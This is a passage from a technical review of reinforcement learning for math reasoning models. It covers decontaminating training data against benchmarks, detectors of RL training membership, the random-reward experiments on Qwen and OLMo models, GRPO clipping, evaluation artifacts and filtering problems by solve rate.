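| Competition date | Catches it | Misses it, as the post has no date |

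Embedding similarity does best here, but a threshold low enough to catch every rewording will also remove problems that merely resemble a test problem. Matching word sequences can also remove too many problems. A new problem might begin with the same sentence about the baker and then ask in how many orders the baker could fill the small and large boxes. Its answer is 35, but the nine-word rule would still delete it.

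A team can use dates to rule out copied test problems without seeing the test. For example, a dataset released in 2025 cannot contain a problem copied from a March 2026 contest. However, contest writers sometimes reuse old ideas, so an older problem in the dataset may still be close to the new one.

### Search, then judge

A two-stage search can use embeddings to find possible matches, then examine those matches more closely. In *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a training set this way, starting from 2.87 million questions and checking them against 14 families of mathematics and science tests.

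1. For each question, an embedding search found the five most similar test problems.
2. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, compared the question with each of the five and decided whether the two were identical or paraphrases.
3. If it answered yes for any of them, the team discarded the question.

The team had used only the training splits of open datasets and avoided known test material. The search still found matches for 90% of the problems in AIME 2024 and in AMC 2023, 76.6% of MATH-500, 35.7% of Minerva Math (a set of university-level science and mathematics questions) and 33.6% of OlympiadBench.

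These rates probably overstate how much of the tests had leaked. He and colleagues print two of the matches, and neither is a copy. One pairs an AIME 2024 problem about paths on an 8 × 8 grid that turn exactly four times with a forum question about all paths on a 20 × 20 grid. The other pairs an AMC problem about the largest amount that coins worth 6, 10 and 15 cannot make, which is 29, with a training question about coins worth 3, 5 and 9, where the answer is 7. Practice on the training question might help a model solve the test problem, but only by teaching it skills that carry over. A team with millions of other questions loses little by deleting these, but a team with less data might want a judge that requires a closer match.

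He and colleagues also reduced overlap by taking most of their questions from Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, whereas most open datasets recombine the same well-formatted competition problems. They turned the site's informal discussions into problems with a final answer. Filtering for difficulty and reliable answers left 95,000 problems, and the team added 8,000 easier ones from an existing dataset. About 82,800 of the resulting 103,000 had no near-identical counterpart in the other open datasets they compared. The process cost $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and took 127,000 GPU hours.

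A dataset drawn from unusual sources can still overlap with tests released later. Huang and colleagues found a DeepMath-103K problem about 1,997 real numbers that is almost identical to one in BeyondAIME, a test that ByteDance released in June 2025, after DeepMath-103K came out. Both evidently come from the same older problem. Teams therefore need to search their training data again whenever they adopt a new test.

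### Tracing 1.45 million problems

Copies spread because dataset makers build on one another's work. Huang and colleagues mapped this borrowing with a method called ATLAS.

1. They read 30 to 50 examples from each dataset and stripped out added instructions, so that the same problem would have the same text everywhere.
2. They computed a hash of each problem and went through the datasets in order of release, linking every repeat to its first appearance.
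3. For problems that still had no known source, they searched for similar texts with embeddings and checked the proposed matches by hand.
4. While more than 1% of the problems remained unexplained, they looked for source collections they had missed and repeated the process.

The method traced over 99.7% of 1,450,827 problems to 20 original sources, such as websites or competitions. Few of the datasets contained much new material. A test problem that enters one of the large shared collections can therefore end up in many training sets, even if their makers never looked at the test.

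Huang and colleagues then compared the training sets with 14 mathematics tests and found 36,148 leaked instances with a similarity of at least 0.9. Some datasets contain entire tests, including Omni-MATH and HARP, which were published for evaluation only. In many other cases, the copy differs only in formatting. The Archimedes problem, for instance, has a similarity of 0.98 with its copy in DeepScaleR's data, as does an OlympiadBench problem with its copy in DAPO-17k.

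One leaked test problem would be hard to catch by comparing answers. Big-Math contains a problem about a game on a row of nine cells, which asks for the greatest possible number of moves as a formula in n. IMO-AnswerBench, a later test, has the same game with n set to 40 and an irrelevant sentence about a genie added. The stored answers look different, but putting n = 40 into the formula gives the test's answer, 200,293,447.

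The total of 36,148 is only a rough guide. It probably includes a test problem once for each dataset that contains it, which would make the number of different problems smaller. But Huang and colleagues also saw substantial further leakage at similarities of around 0.8, especially where someone had converted a multiple-choice question to an open one. Even if all 36,148 were different problems, they would make up only 2.5% of the collection, so a typical team would lose little training data by removing them.

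### What happens to scores

If leaked problems inflated scores, removing them should lower scores. Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepScaleR and on DAPO-17k, with and without the leaked problems. AMO-Bench is a set of very hard competition-style problems, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a test of expert-level questions.

| Test | DeepScaleR, original | DeepScaleR, cleaned | DAPO, original | DAPO, cleaned |
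|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva Math | 33.9 | 34.7 | 36.8 | 35.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.0 | 38.8 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| HLE | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.7 | 61.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| AMO-Bench | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Average of these seven | 24.4 | 26.1 | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 75.9 | 79.4 | 77.7 |

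The averages rose slightly instead of falling. They also rose for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, from 14.1 to 14.7 with DeepScaleR and from 14.6 to 15.0 with DAPO. Huang and colleagues suggest that the leaked problems may have been noisy or hard to learn from.

The gains are too small and uneven to support that explanation. With DeepScaleR, more than half of the 8B model's gain comes from AIME 2024, where 6.5 points amount to about two questions. Without the two AIME exams, the average gain is about half a point. With DAPO, the gain of 0.2 may not exist. Elsewhere in the paper, the average for the same model and cleaned data is 29.3, which would turn the gain into a loss of 0.1.

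The average also leaves out MATH-500, because Huang and colleagues used that test to choose the best version of the model from each run. MATH-500 scores fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points in three of the four comparisons, as expected if leaks had inflated them. But the score of the 8B model trained on DeepScaleR rose by 2.9 points, even though DeepScaleR is the dataset with at least 100 known MATH-500 problems. The safest reading is that removing the leaks did no visible harm and that any inflation was too small for this experiment to detect.

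Leaked test problems probably inflate scores only a little in a run like this. Training lasted at most 500 steps of 128 problems, or 64,000 problems counting repeats, so the model trained on each leaked problem fewer than two times in DeepScaleR and fewer than four in DAPO. Reinforcement learning also never shows the model the reference answer, so the model learns nothing from a leaked problem that it never solves. These base models may also have been trained on some of the test problems in pretraining, in which case a later leak would add less.

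In two experiments, researchers deliberately trained models on test problems. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added half the questions from six tests to either the first or the second training stage. In the first, the model imitated a stronger model's worked solutions, and in the second it had a short run of GRPO. The table gives average scores on the six tests.

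| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Clean imitation only | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| Imitation with test questions | 47.2 | 40.7 |
| Clean imitation, then clean reinforcement learning | 40.5 | 35.4 |
| Clean imitation, then reinforcement learning with test questions | 39.7 | 37.6 |

Training on test questions raised scores by seven to nine points when the questions came with worked solutions to copy. In reinforcement learning, including them made no consistent difference, as one model lost 0.8 points and the other gained 2.2.

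Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, found an effect by comparing leaked problems with unleaked ones. They chose 128 MATH-500 problems that Qwen2-7B solved on some attempts but not all, and put 64 of them into a GRPO training set of 640. Before training, the model's accuracy was 14.1% on the 64 leaked problems and 13.2% on the other 64. After about two passes through the data, it was 17.0% on the leaked problems and 8.8% on the others, widening the gap from 0.9 points to 8.2.

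The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points, so its size is very uncertain. More than half of the growth came from worse results on the unleaked problems, which is hard to explain by memorisation of the leaked ones. If the estimate of 8.2 points is right and a fifth of a test has leaked, the formula gives an inflation of 1.6 points. That would not matter much when reinforcement learning raises a score by 20 points, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two methods with similar scores.

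Repetition can make the effect of leaked test problems much larger. In one case, 80 passes through AIME 2024 without the answers tripled the score of Zuo and colleagues' model. A leak is therefore a greater risk for a team that makes dozens of passes through a small training set than for one that makes a single pass through a large set.

### Detecting contamination after training

A team with access to the training data can search it for test problems. Many developers release a model without the problems they used for reinforcement learning, so outsiders often have to look for traces of test problems in the model itself.

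Pretraining and imitation leave fairly clear traces of leaked problems. Both raise the probability of particular texts, so a text to which the model gives an unusually high probability was probably in the data. Reinforcement learning instead rewards responses that the policy wrote itself, which outsiders don't have. Dai and colleagues tested two standard probability-based detectors on their leaked problems after each kind of training. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen leaked problem above a randomly chosen unleaked one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. After two passes of imitation, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.92. After reinforcement learning, they scored 0.49 and 0.50, although the gap between the model's accuracy on leaked and unleaked problems had widened.

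Newer detectors look for changes in how the policy responds. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of solutions a policy writes, especially for problems it has practised. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measured this narrowing in Qwen2.5-7B after 200 steps. When the model's solutions were grouped by structure, 45% of the practised problems had no more than two groups, compared with 22% of unpractised problems.

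Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, needs only the model's responses.

1. Draw 32 responses to the problem.
2. For each pair, count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one.
3. For each response, keep the distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. Average the ten smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the model practised the problem.

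Suppose the detector uses only four responses per problem and averages the two smallest nearest-neighbour distances. If the distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 for one problem and 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 for another, the averages are 0.1 and 0.4, so the first problem is more likely to have been in the training set. The detector uses the closest responses because a policy may settle on several standard solutions and repeat each with small variations.

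Self-Critique, a contamination test from *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* by Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), prompts the model for a solution and then for a different one. It measures the model's uncertainty at each token as the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the possible next tokens. If the uncertainty rises and falls in the same places in both solutions, the model has probably stayed with an approach it practised in training.

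Two other detectors need the model's parameters. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) blanks out key information in a problem and measures how much the model's internal activations change, compared with the change for similar problems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, compare the model with its version from before reinforcement learning. Their method, DIBA, measures how far training changed the success rate on a problem and the probabilities of the responses.

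| Detector | What it needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique | Responses and token probabilities | 0.70 and 0.64 on two models |
| Min-kNN Distance | Responses only | 0.70 on average over eight models |
| LaRA | The model's parameters | 0.63, 0.80 and 0.54 on three models |
| DIBA | The parameters before and after training | About 0.8 |

These figures are better than guessing but too low to show that a particular problem leaked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen problems, LaRA identified 19%, 46% and 4% of the problems used in training its three models.

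Some of the results also look better than they should, because the practised and unseen problems came from different sources. Gwak and colleagues took every unseen problem from AIME 2026 and the practised ones from each model's own training data. For four released models, Zhang and colleagues took the unseen problems from five tests, some very hard. A detector could do well on such sets by recognising difficult problems, since a model's attempts at those may vary more whether or not it has practised them.

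The scores of an older detector, perplexity, support this suspicion. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, and it should be of little use after reinforcement learning. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it averaged 0.67 on the four released models, but 0.53 on four models that researchers had trained on logic puzzles, where the unseen problems were similar puzzles. Min-kNN Distance fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, so it seems to detect training on the problems as well as differences in source.

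Self-Critique was less reliable when other researchers tested it. Its AUC averaged 0.51 over the eight models that Zhang and colleagues used, and was 0.70, 0.44 and 0.42 on the three models in *LaRA*. The original AIME results used only 15 leaked and 15 unleaked problems from each year. With so few problems, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09.

DIBA has the highest typical score but the most demanding requirements. In its main tests, Liu and colleagues also gave it labelled examples from the same kind of data as the training set. It works less well on problems that the model already solved consistently before reinforcement learning, because these problems produce few updates and so leave little trace. Leaks of these problems are also the least worrying, since the model's score on them had little room to rise.

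The leaks that inflate scores most may be harder to detect. Wang and colleagues found that even a brief round of GRPO weakens the evidence of contamination from imitation training that included test questions. After reinforcement learning without those questions, their contaminated Qwen model still scored 45.6, five points more than the model trained without them throughout.

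## Test problems in the pretraining data and gains from random rewards

Removing test problems from the reinforcement learning data does not prevent contamination if the model already saw them in pretraining. Pretraining data includes much of the public web, including repositories that contain test problems and their solutions.

Leaks of this kind may explain a result that seems to weaken the case for correct answer keys. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so at face value almost three quarters of the gain needed no answer key.

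### The random-reward experiment

The team trained the model with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems for 300 steps, with 16 responses per problem. The runs differed in the rule for rewarding responses. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | Responses that earn 1 | MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the reference answer | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | Those that match the commonest of 64 answers from the untrained model | 76.5% |
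| Incorrect | Those that match a majority answer marked as wrong | 73.5% |
| Random | Any response, with probability one half | 70.8% |
| Format | Those with any answer in a box | 63.2% |

Zhu and Kang re-verified that dataset and found that some of the "incorrect" answers were right. Such errors can't explain the gains from random rewards, because those rewards didn't depend on the answers. Rewarding responses with probability 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. A probability of zero had no effect, because every response in a group then received the same reward.

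Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models, including four Llama models from Meta and two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, and got very different results. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, which was less reliable. The OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. On the Llama models, random and incorrect rewards almost never helped and often lowered the score. The team also reran TTRL, the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, which worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others.

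A random reward carries no information about which responses are correct, so any gain from it must come from the training algorithm acting on something the model could already do. Researchers disagree about what that is.

### Recalling the test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen had memorised the test. They gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether the models could write the rest. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The first 40% of its text mentions neither 2²⁴ nor powers. Given only that part, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question and answered it correctly, while Llama3.1-8B invented a different question.

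The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing text exactly when it had the first 60% of the problem.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

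Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The Qwen2.5 models could not complete any problems from the last two tests, which appeared after the models did.

The probe is less informative when it reveals more of the text, because the last few words of a problem are often predictable. Given 80% of the text, even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) therefore compared old tests with new ones. Given the same share of the text, the later model Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58.2% of MATH-500 problems correctly and none from AIME 2025. Qwen models had no consistent advantage at completing general-knowledge questions, so they are not just unusually good at finishing sentences.

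This is strong evidence that Qwen models memorised much of MATH-500, but it does not establish that random rewards work by bringing those memories out. Results on the two AIME exams suggest that they do, though each exam has only 30 questions. According to Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

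### A newly generated arithmetic test

If Qwen is good enough at mathematics to improve with almost any reward, random rewards should also work on problems it has never seen. Wu and colleagues tested this with a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step expressions.

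A typical answer is 8586.00036544592, which a model will almost never match exactly. For the runs with correct rewards, the team therefore gave partial credit for being close:

r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 110 earns 0.45.

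With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 responses from the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced small gains at most, which faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. When the team inverted the reward, performance quickly collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never did better than the best of 16 responses from its untrained version.

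Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment is evidence that ability alone doesn't explain the gains, but the two tests differ in more than contamination. MATH-500 has word problems with short answers, and a model can lose many points there by presenting answers badly or choosing a poor method. Correcting those faults would raise scores less on long decimal arithmetic. New word problems would have made a closer comparison.

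### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorisation inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first by tracking its perplexity during training with incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell while that of the full text, including the problem, rose. The model got better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the problems. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose.

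Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced. Copying from the feed-forward parts of layers 18 to 20 reproduced much of it, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that the middle layers trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. By strengthening or weakening particular units in these layers, they could raise or lower the model's scores on tests they considered contaminated.

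The evidence from these experiments is stronger on where the change occurs than on whether it is memory. The team treated problems that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which partly assumes the conclusion. One of the two tests it counted as contaminated was Minerva Math, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of those problems in the partial-prompt probe. The comparison with Llama is also limited, because Llama hardly improves with such rewards, so there is little to trace.

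Yan and colleagues also found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, which the model cannot have memorised. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The team attributes this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, so even their explanation allows for gains without leakage.

### Clipping

Shao and colleagues proposed that the training algorithm itself turns random rewards into a useful signal. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses. To keep the policy from changing too much, it tracks the ratio

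ρ = π_new / π_old

between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the response. *Clipping* switches off an update that would push this ratio further outside a fixed range, here 0.8 to 1.2. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally likely to fall on any token, so without clipping they cancel on average. With clipping, they cancel only inside the range.

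| Ratio ρ | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the probability | None | Upwards |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises it | Lowers it | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Lowers it | Downwards |

This affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never passes the limit. A token that starts at 0.02 gets the downward push as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Random rewards can therefore make a model do more of what it already tends to do.

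One such tendency of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to write Python code in its reasoning, though it cannot run the code and has to predict the output itself. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. It was right in 60.9% of those and in only about 28% of the others. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its responses.

The habit of using Python helps the model even without training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each response with a sentence about using Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Strengthening a habit therefore helps only if it suits the model and the task. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker also rewarded wrong responses containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound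 checker.

Writing code cannot explain all the gains. When the team rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. In *Mirage or Method?*, Llama improved with such rewards on two logic tasks while writing almost no code.

The evidence that clipping explains the gains is also mixed. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by about 21 points with clipping, but brought no reliable improvement over 650 steps without it. However, two of the team's three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth. When the team instead deleted the clipping step, results varied greatly between runs, and some runs still reached high scores. Clipping may make an improvement more likely, but it does not seem to be necessary.

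Clipping and contamination are compatible explanations, because clipping could strengthen memorised answers as easily as a habit of writing code. Wu and colleagues also make this argument. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues give clipping a more prominent role and add that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect improved ability.

### The strength of the starting model

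Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the importance of both clipping and contamination. They calculated an upper bound on clipping's direct contribution under random rewards and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping instead makes the policy more certain of its outputs, which can help or harm depending on the outputs.

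They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. A random reward does harm when it reinforces a wrong response, and a stronger model produces fewer wrong responses. In the marble example, six of eight responses were wrong, so rewarding each response with probability one half would reinforce three wrong ones on average. If only two were wrong, it would reinforce one on average.

This explains why random rewards might do less damage to a strong model, but it explains less clearly why they would improve it. Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the unrewarded ones, and GRPO makes those unrewarded responses less likely.

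Chen and colleagues also report gains from random rewards in models from the Llama and QwQ families, with up to 32 billion parameters. These results count against any explanation that depends on peculiarities of Qwen2.5-Math. But most of their tests used MATH-500, so they could not fully rule out leakage. A clean test would need new problems and a model whose training history researchers know.

### Random rewards on new problems

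*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came close to such a test. The developers of OLMo-2-7B released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining, mostly on web text, and during mid-training, a later stage that uses selected, more task-focused data. Mao and colleagues trained many of these checkpoints for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems. For each of three representative checkpoints, they did four runs with correct rewards and eight with random rewards.

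- After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. The average gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
- At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards then raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by 4.3.
- After another 5 billion tokens, early in mid-training, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average.

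The test problems were new, so the model could not have memorised their answers. Leaked test problems therefore cannot fully explain gains from random rewards, although the model may well have seen problems of the same type in mid-training.

Hardly any individual run gained close to the average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%. Given that average, the other four must have finished at about 8% to 17% on average, close to where they started. The effect also appeared and disappeared during mid-training. Across twelve checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them.

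Mao and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the responses explains the gains. They saved responses from the last pretraining checkpoint and the early mid-training checkpoint, then trained both models on each set. Within a set, both models received the same responses with the same random rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

| Source of the responses | Model trained on them | Accuracy before | Best run | Average gain |
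|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The mid-training model gained more from either set. Both models had the same number of wrong responses rewarded by chance, so that number cannot explain the difference in gains, contrary to the simplest version of Chen and colleagues' argument. Some property of the model must also matter.

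The best runs are a poor guide to what random rewards usually do. In the second row, the best of the 16 runs gained 66.5 points, which alone contributes 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain. Finding the best run also requires grading all 16 models against an answer key.

Mao and colleagues also trained a later checkpoint on questions made of random tokens. With the usual instruction to solve a problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on the last line, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can hardly have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so it must have become better at using what it already knew. Mao and colleagues concede that this improvement could be superficial, such as producing answers more reliably.

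### Prompts, answer boxes and extra attempts

Some gains disappear when the untrained model gets a better prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, greatly lowered the scores of Qwen base models, which had never been trained to use it. Without the template, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as it did after training with random rewards. Much of the apparent improvement therefore only made up for an unsuitable prompt.

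Shao and colleagues found in their web post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. That is only two points less than the gain from random rewards.

Learning to put answers where the grading program reads them can also raise scores. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a reward for format alone raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by about 29 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it more. During training on a single problem, accuracy on some tests, including MATH-500, kept rising after most responses had a boxed answer, which suggests that more than formatting improved.

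Grading programs differ in strictness. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the gain outside the training subject comes from answer format. It describes a fallback rule in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code: if the expected answer is a letter from A to E and the program has not extracted one, it searches the text for a letter. A response can therefore be marked right by this program and wrong by a stricter one.

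Comparisons are also unfair when the trained model gets more attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its pass@8 is 83%. Comparing the trained model's pass@8 with the base model's pass@1 would then show a gain of 63 points even if training had changed nothing.

Tu and colleagues checked published scores by retesting the models with the same prompts and grading program, averaging the scores from 32 single attempts at each question. These are some of their results on AIME 2024.

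| Model | Published score | Score in the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Most of these scores fell, one by almost 16 points. The differences don't show the effect of the number of attempts alone, because prompts and sampling settings also changed. Chance also affects the scores. Tu and colleagues estimate that the random seed and sampling settings by themselves can move a score on a 30-question AIME exam by three to five points.

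### Baselines for a claimed gain

Answer keys are still needed despite the random-reward result. For the OLMo checkpoint at the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3, so nearly all of the gain depended on the key. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points, but this gap may understate the key's value because memorised answers can raise both scores. The rise from 49.4% to 78.5% is an even worse measure of that value, since a change of prompt could have produced much of it.

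A team that wants to credit a gain to its answer key, or to its choice of problems, therefore needs more than a score from before training. Each of these baselines accounts for a different source of improvement:

- *The untrained model with a good prompt.* Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which costs nothing to train.
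- *A format-only reward.* This shows how much the model gains by presenting its answers properly.
- *A random reward.* This shows how much the training process brings out without any information about correctness.

All of these models should get the same number of attempts and equally long training runs. After 150 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 71.4% with the format reward and 65.0% with the random reward, but by step 300 the random reward was ahead.

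At least one test should be newer than the model. For Qwen2.5, AIME 2025 is new enough, but MATH-500 is not. Later models will need newer tests, and a single contest has too few questions to reveal small differences. Generated problems can provide enough questions, though they cover a narrower range of mathematics.

The team should also repeat the experiment on a model from another family, since a method that works only on Qwen may depend on what Qwen learned in pretraining. OLMo is a useful choice because its training data are public, so researchers can search them for test problems.

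Random-reward baselines need more than the three runs that Tu and colleagues recommend as a minimum for any claimed gain. If a random reward succeeds in half of all runs, as it did early in OLMo's mid-training, all three runs will fail to show the effect one time in eight. If it succeeds in one run out of 16, all three will fail to show it 82% of the time.

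## Difficulty, diversity and number of problems

Even with correct answer keys, a reliable checker and no test problems in its training set, a team can choose problems that are too hard or too easy for the policy, too similar to each other, or too few for the length of the run. The filtering rule does not address difficulty, diversity or number, but a strict filter affects all three because the problems it removes differ from the ones it keeps.

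### Why difficulty depends on the policy

In reinforcement learning, a problem's difficulty is measured by its *solve rate* p, the probability that the current policy answers it correctly in one attempt. The marble problem had a solve rate of about 25%. A stronger model might solve it every time and so learn nothing from it.

The solve rate sets the size of the update. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean reward is p. Once GRPO has subtracted the mean, a correct response is left with 1 − p and a wrong one with −p. The average square of these values is the variance of the reward:

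p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate, is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. In a large group, the multiplier in Bay and Yearick's formula is √(p(1 − p)) for GRPO and p(1 − p) for Dr. GRPO. A problem with a solve rate of 5% gets 44% of the largest possible multiplier in GRPO, but only 19% in Dr. GRPO.

The answers in a small group may also be all correct or all wrong. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group of eight contains both correct and wrong answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

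| Solve rate | Variance | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 34% | 96% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 34% | 96% |

A problem that the policy solves 5% of the time is more useful than one it solves 95% of the time, although the formulas treat them alike. The policy has little left to learn from the easier problem. On the harder one, each mixed group strengthens a solution that the policy rarely finds, and as the solve rate rises, the problem moves into the range where updates are largest. A problem that starts at 50% soon becomes too easy. The variance is therefore a better measure of a problem's value for the next step than of its value over a whole run.

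The last column shows how some teams can train on very hard problems. In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses per problem and found that larger groups raised accuracy in fewer steps. They held the number of problems fixed, so the larger groups also used more computation. A team with many problems at a 5% solve rate could instead split 64 responses evenly among eight of them, which would give 2.7 mixed groups on average, compared with 0.96 from a single problem.

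### Filtering by solve rate

Many teams estimate solve rates before training and discard problems outside a chosen range. *Ring-lite* (Ling Team, 2025) did this for a small reasoning model from Inclusion AI, and *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did it to study very long reasoning. *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that removes only easy questions.

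| Team | Dropped as too easy | Dropped as too hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | At least 30% of 16 responses are correct | None of the 16 is correct |
| Ling Team | The team's own starting model is always right | Neither that model nor DeepSeek-R1 is ever right |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Weak models are always right, or small models are right without reasoning in any of eight tries | Strong models are never right |
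| Akter and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B is right | No limit |

Li and colleagues similarly describe their 62,000 problems for MiroMind-M1 as challenging, and say the main public datasets are designed for a balance of medium difficulty.

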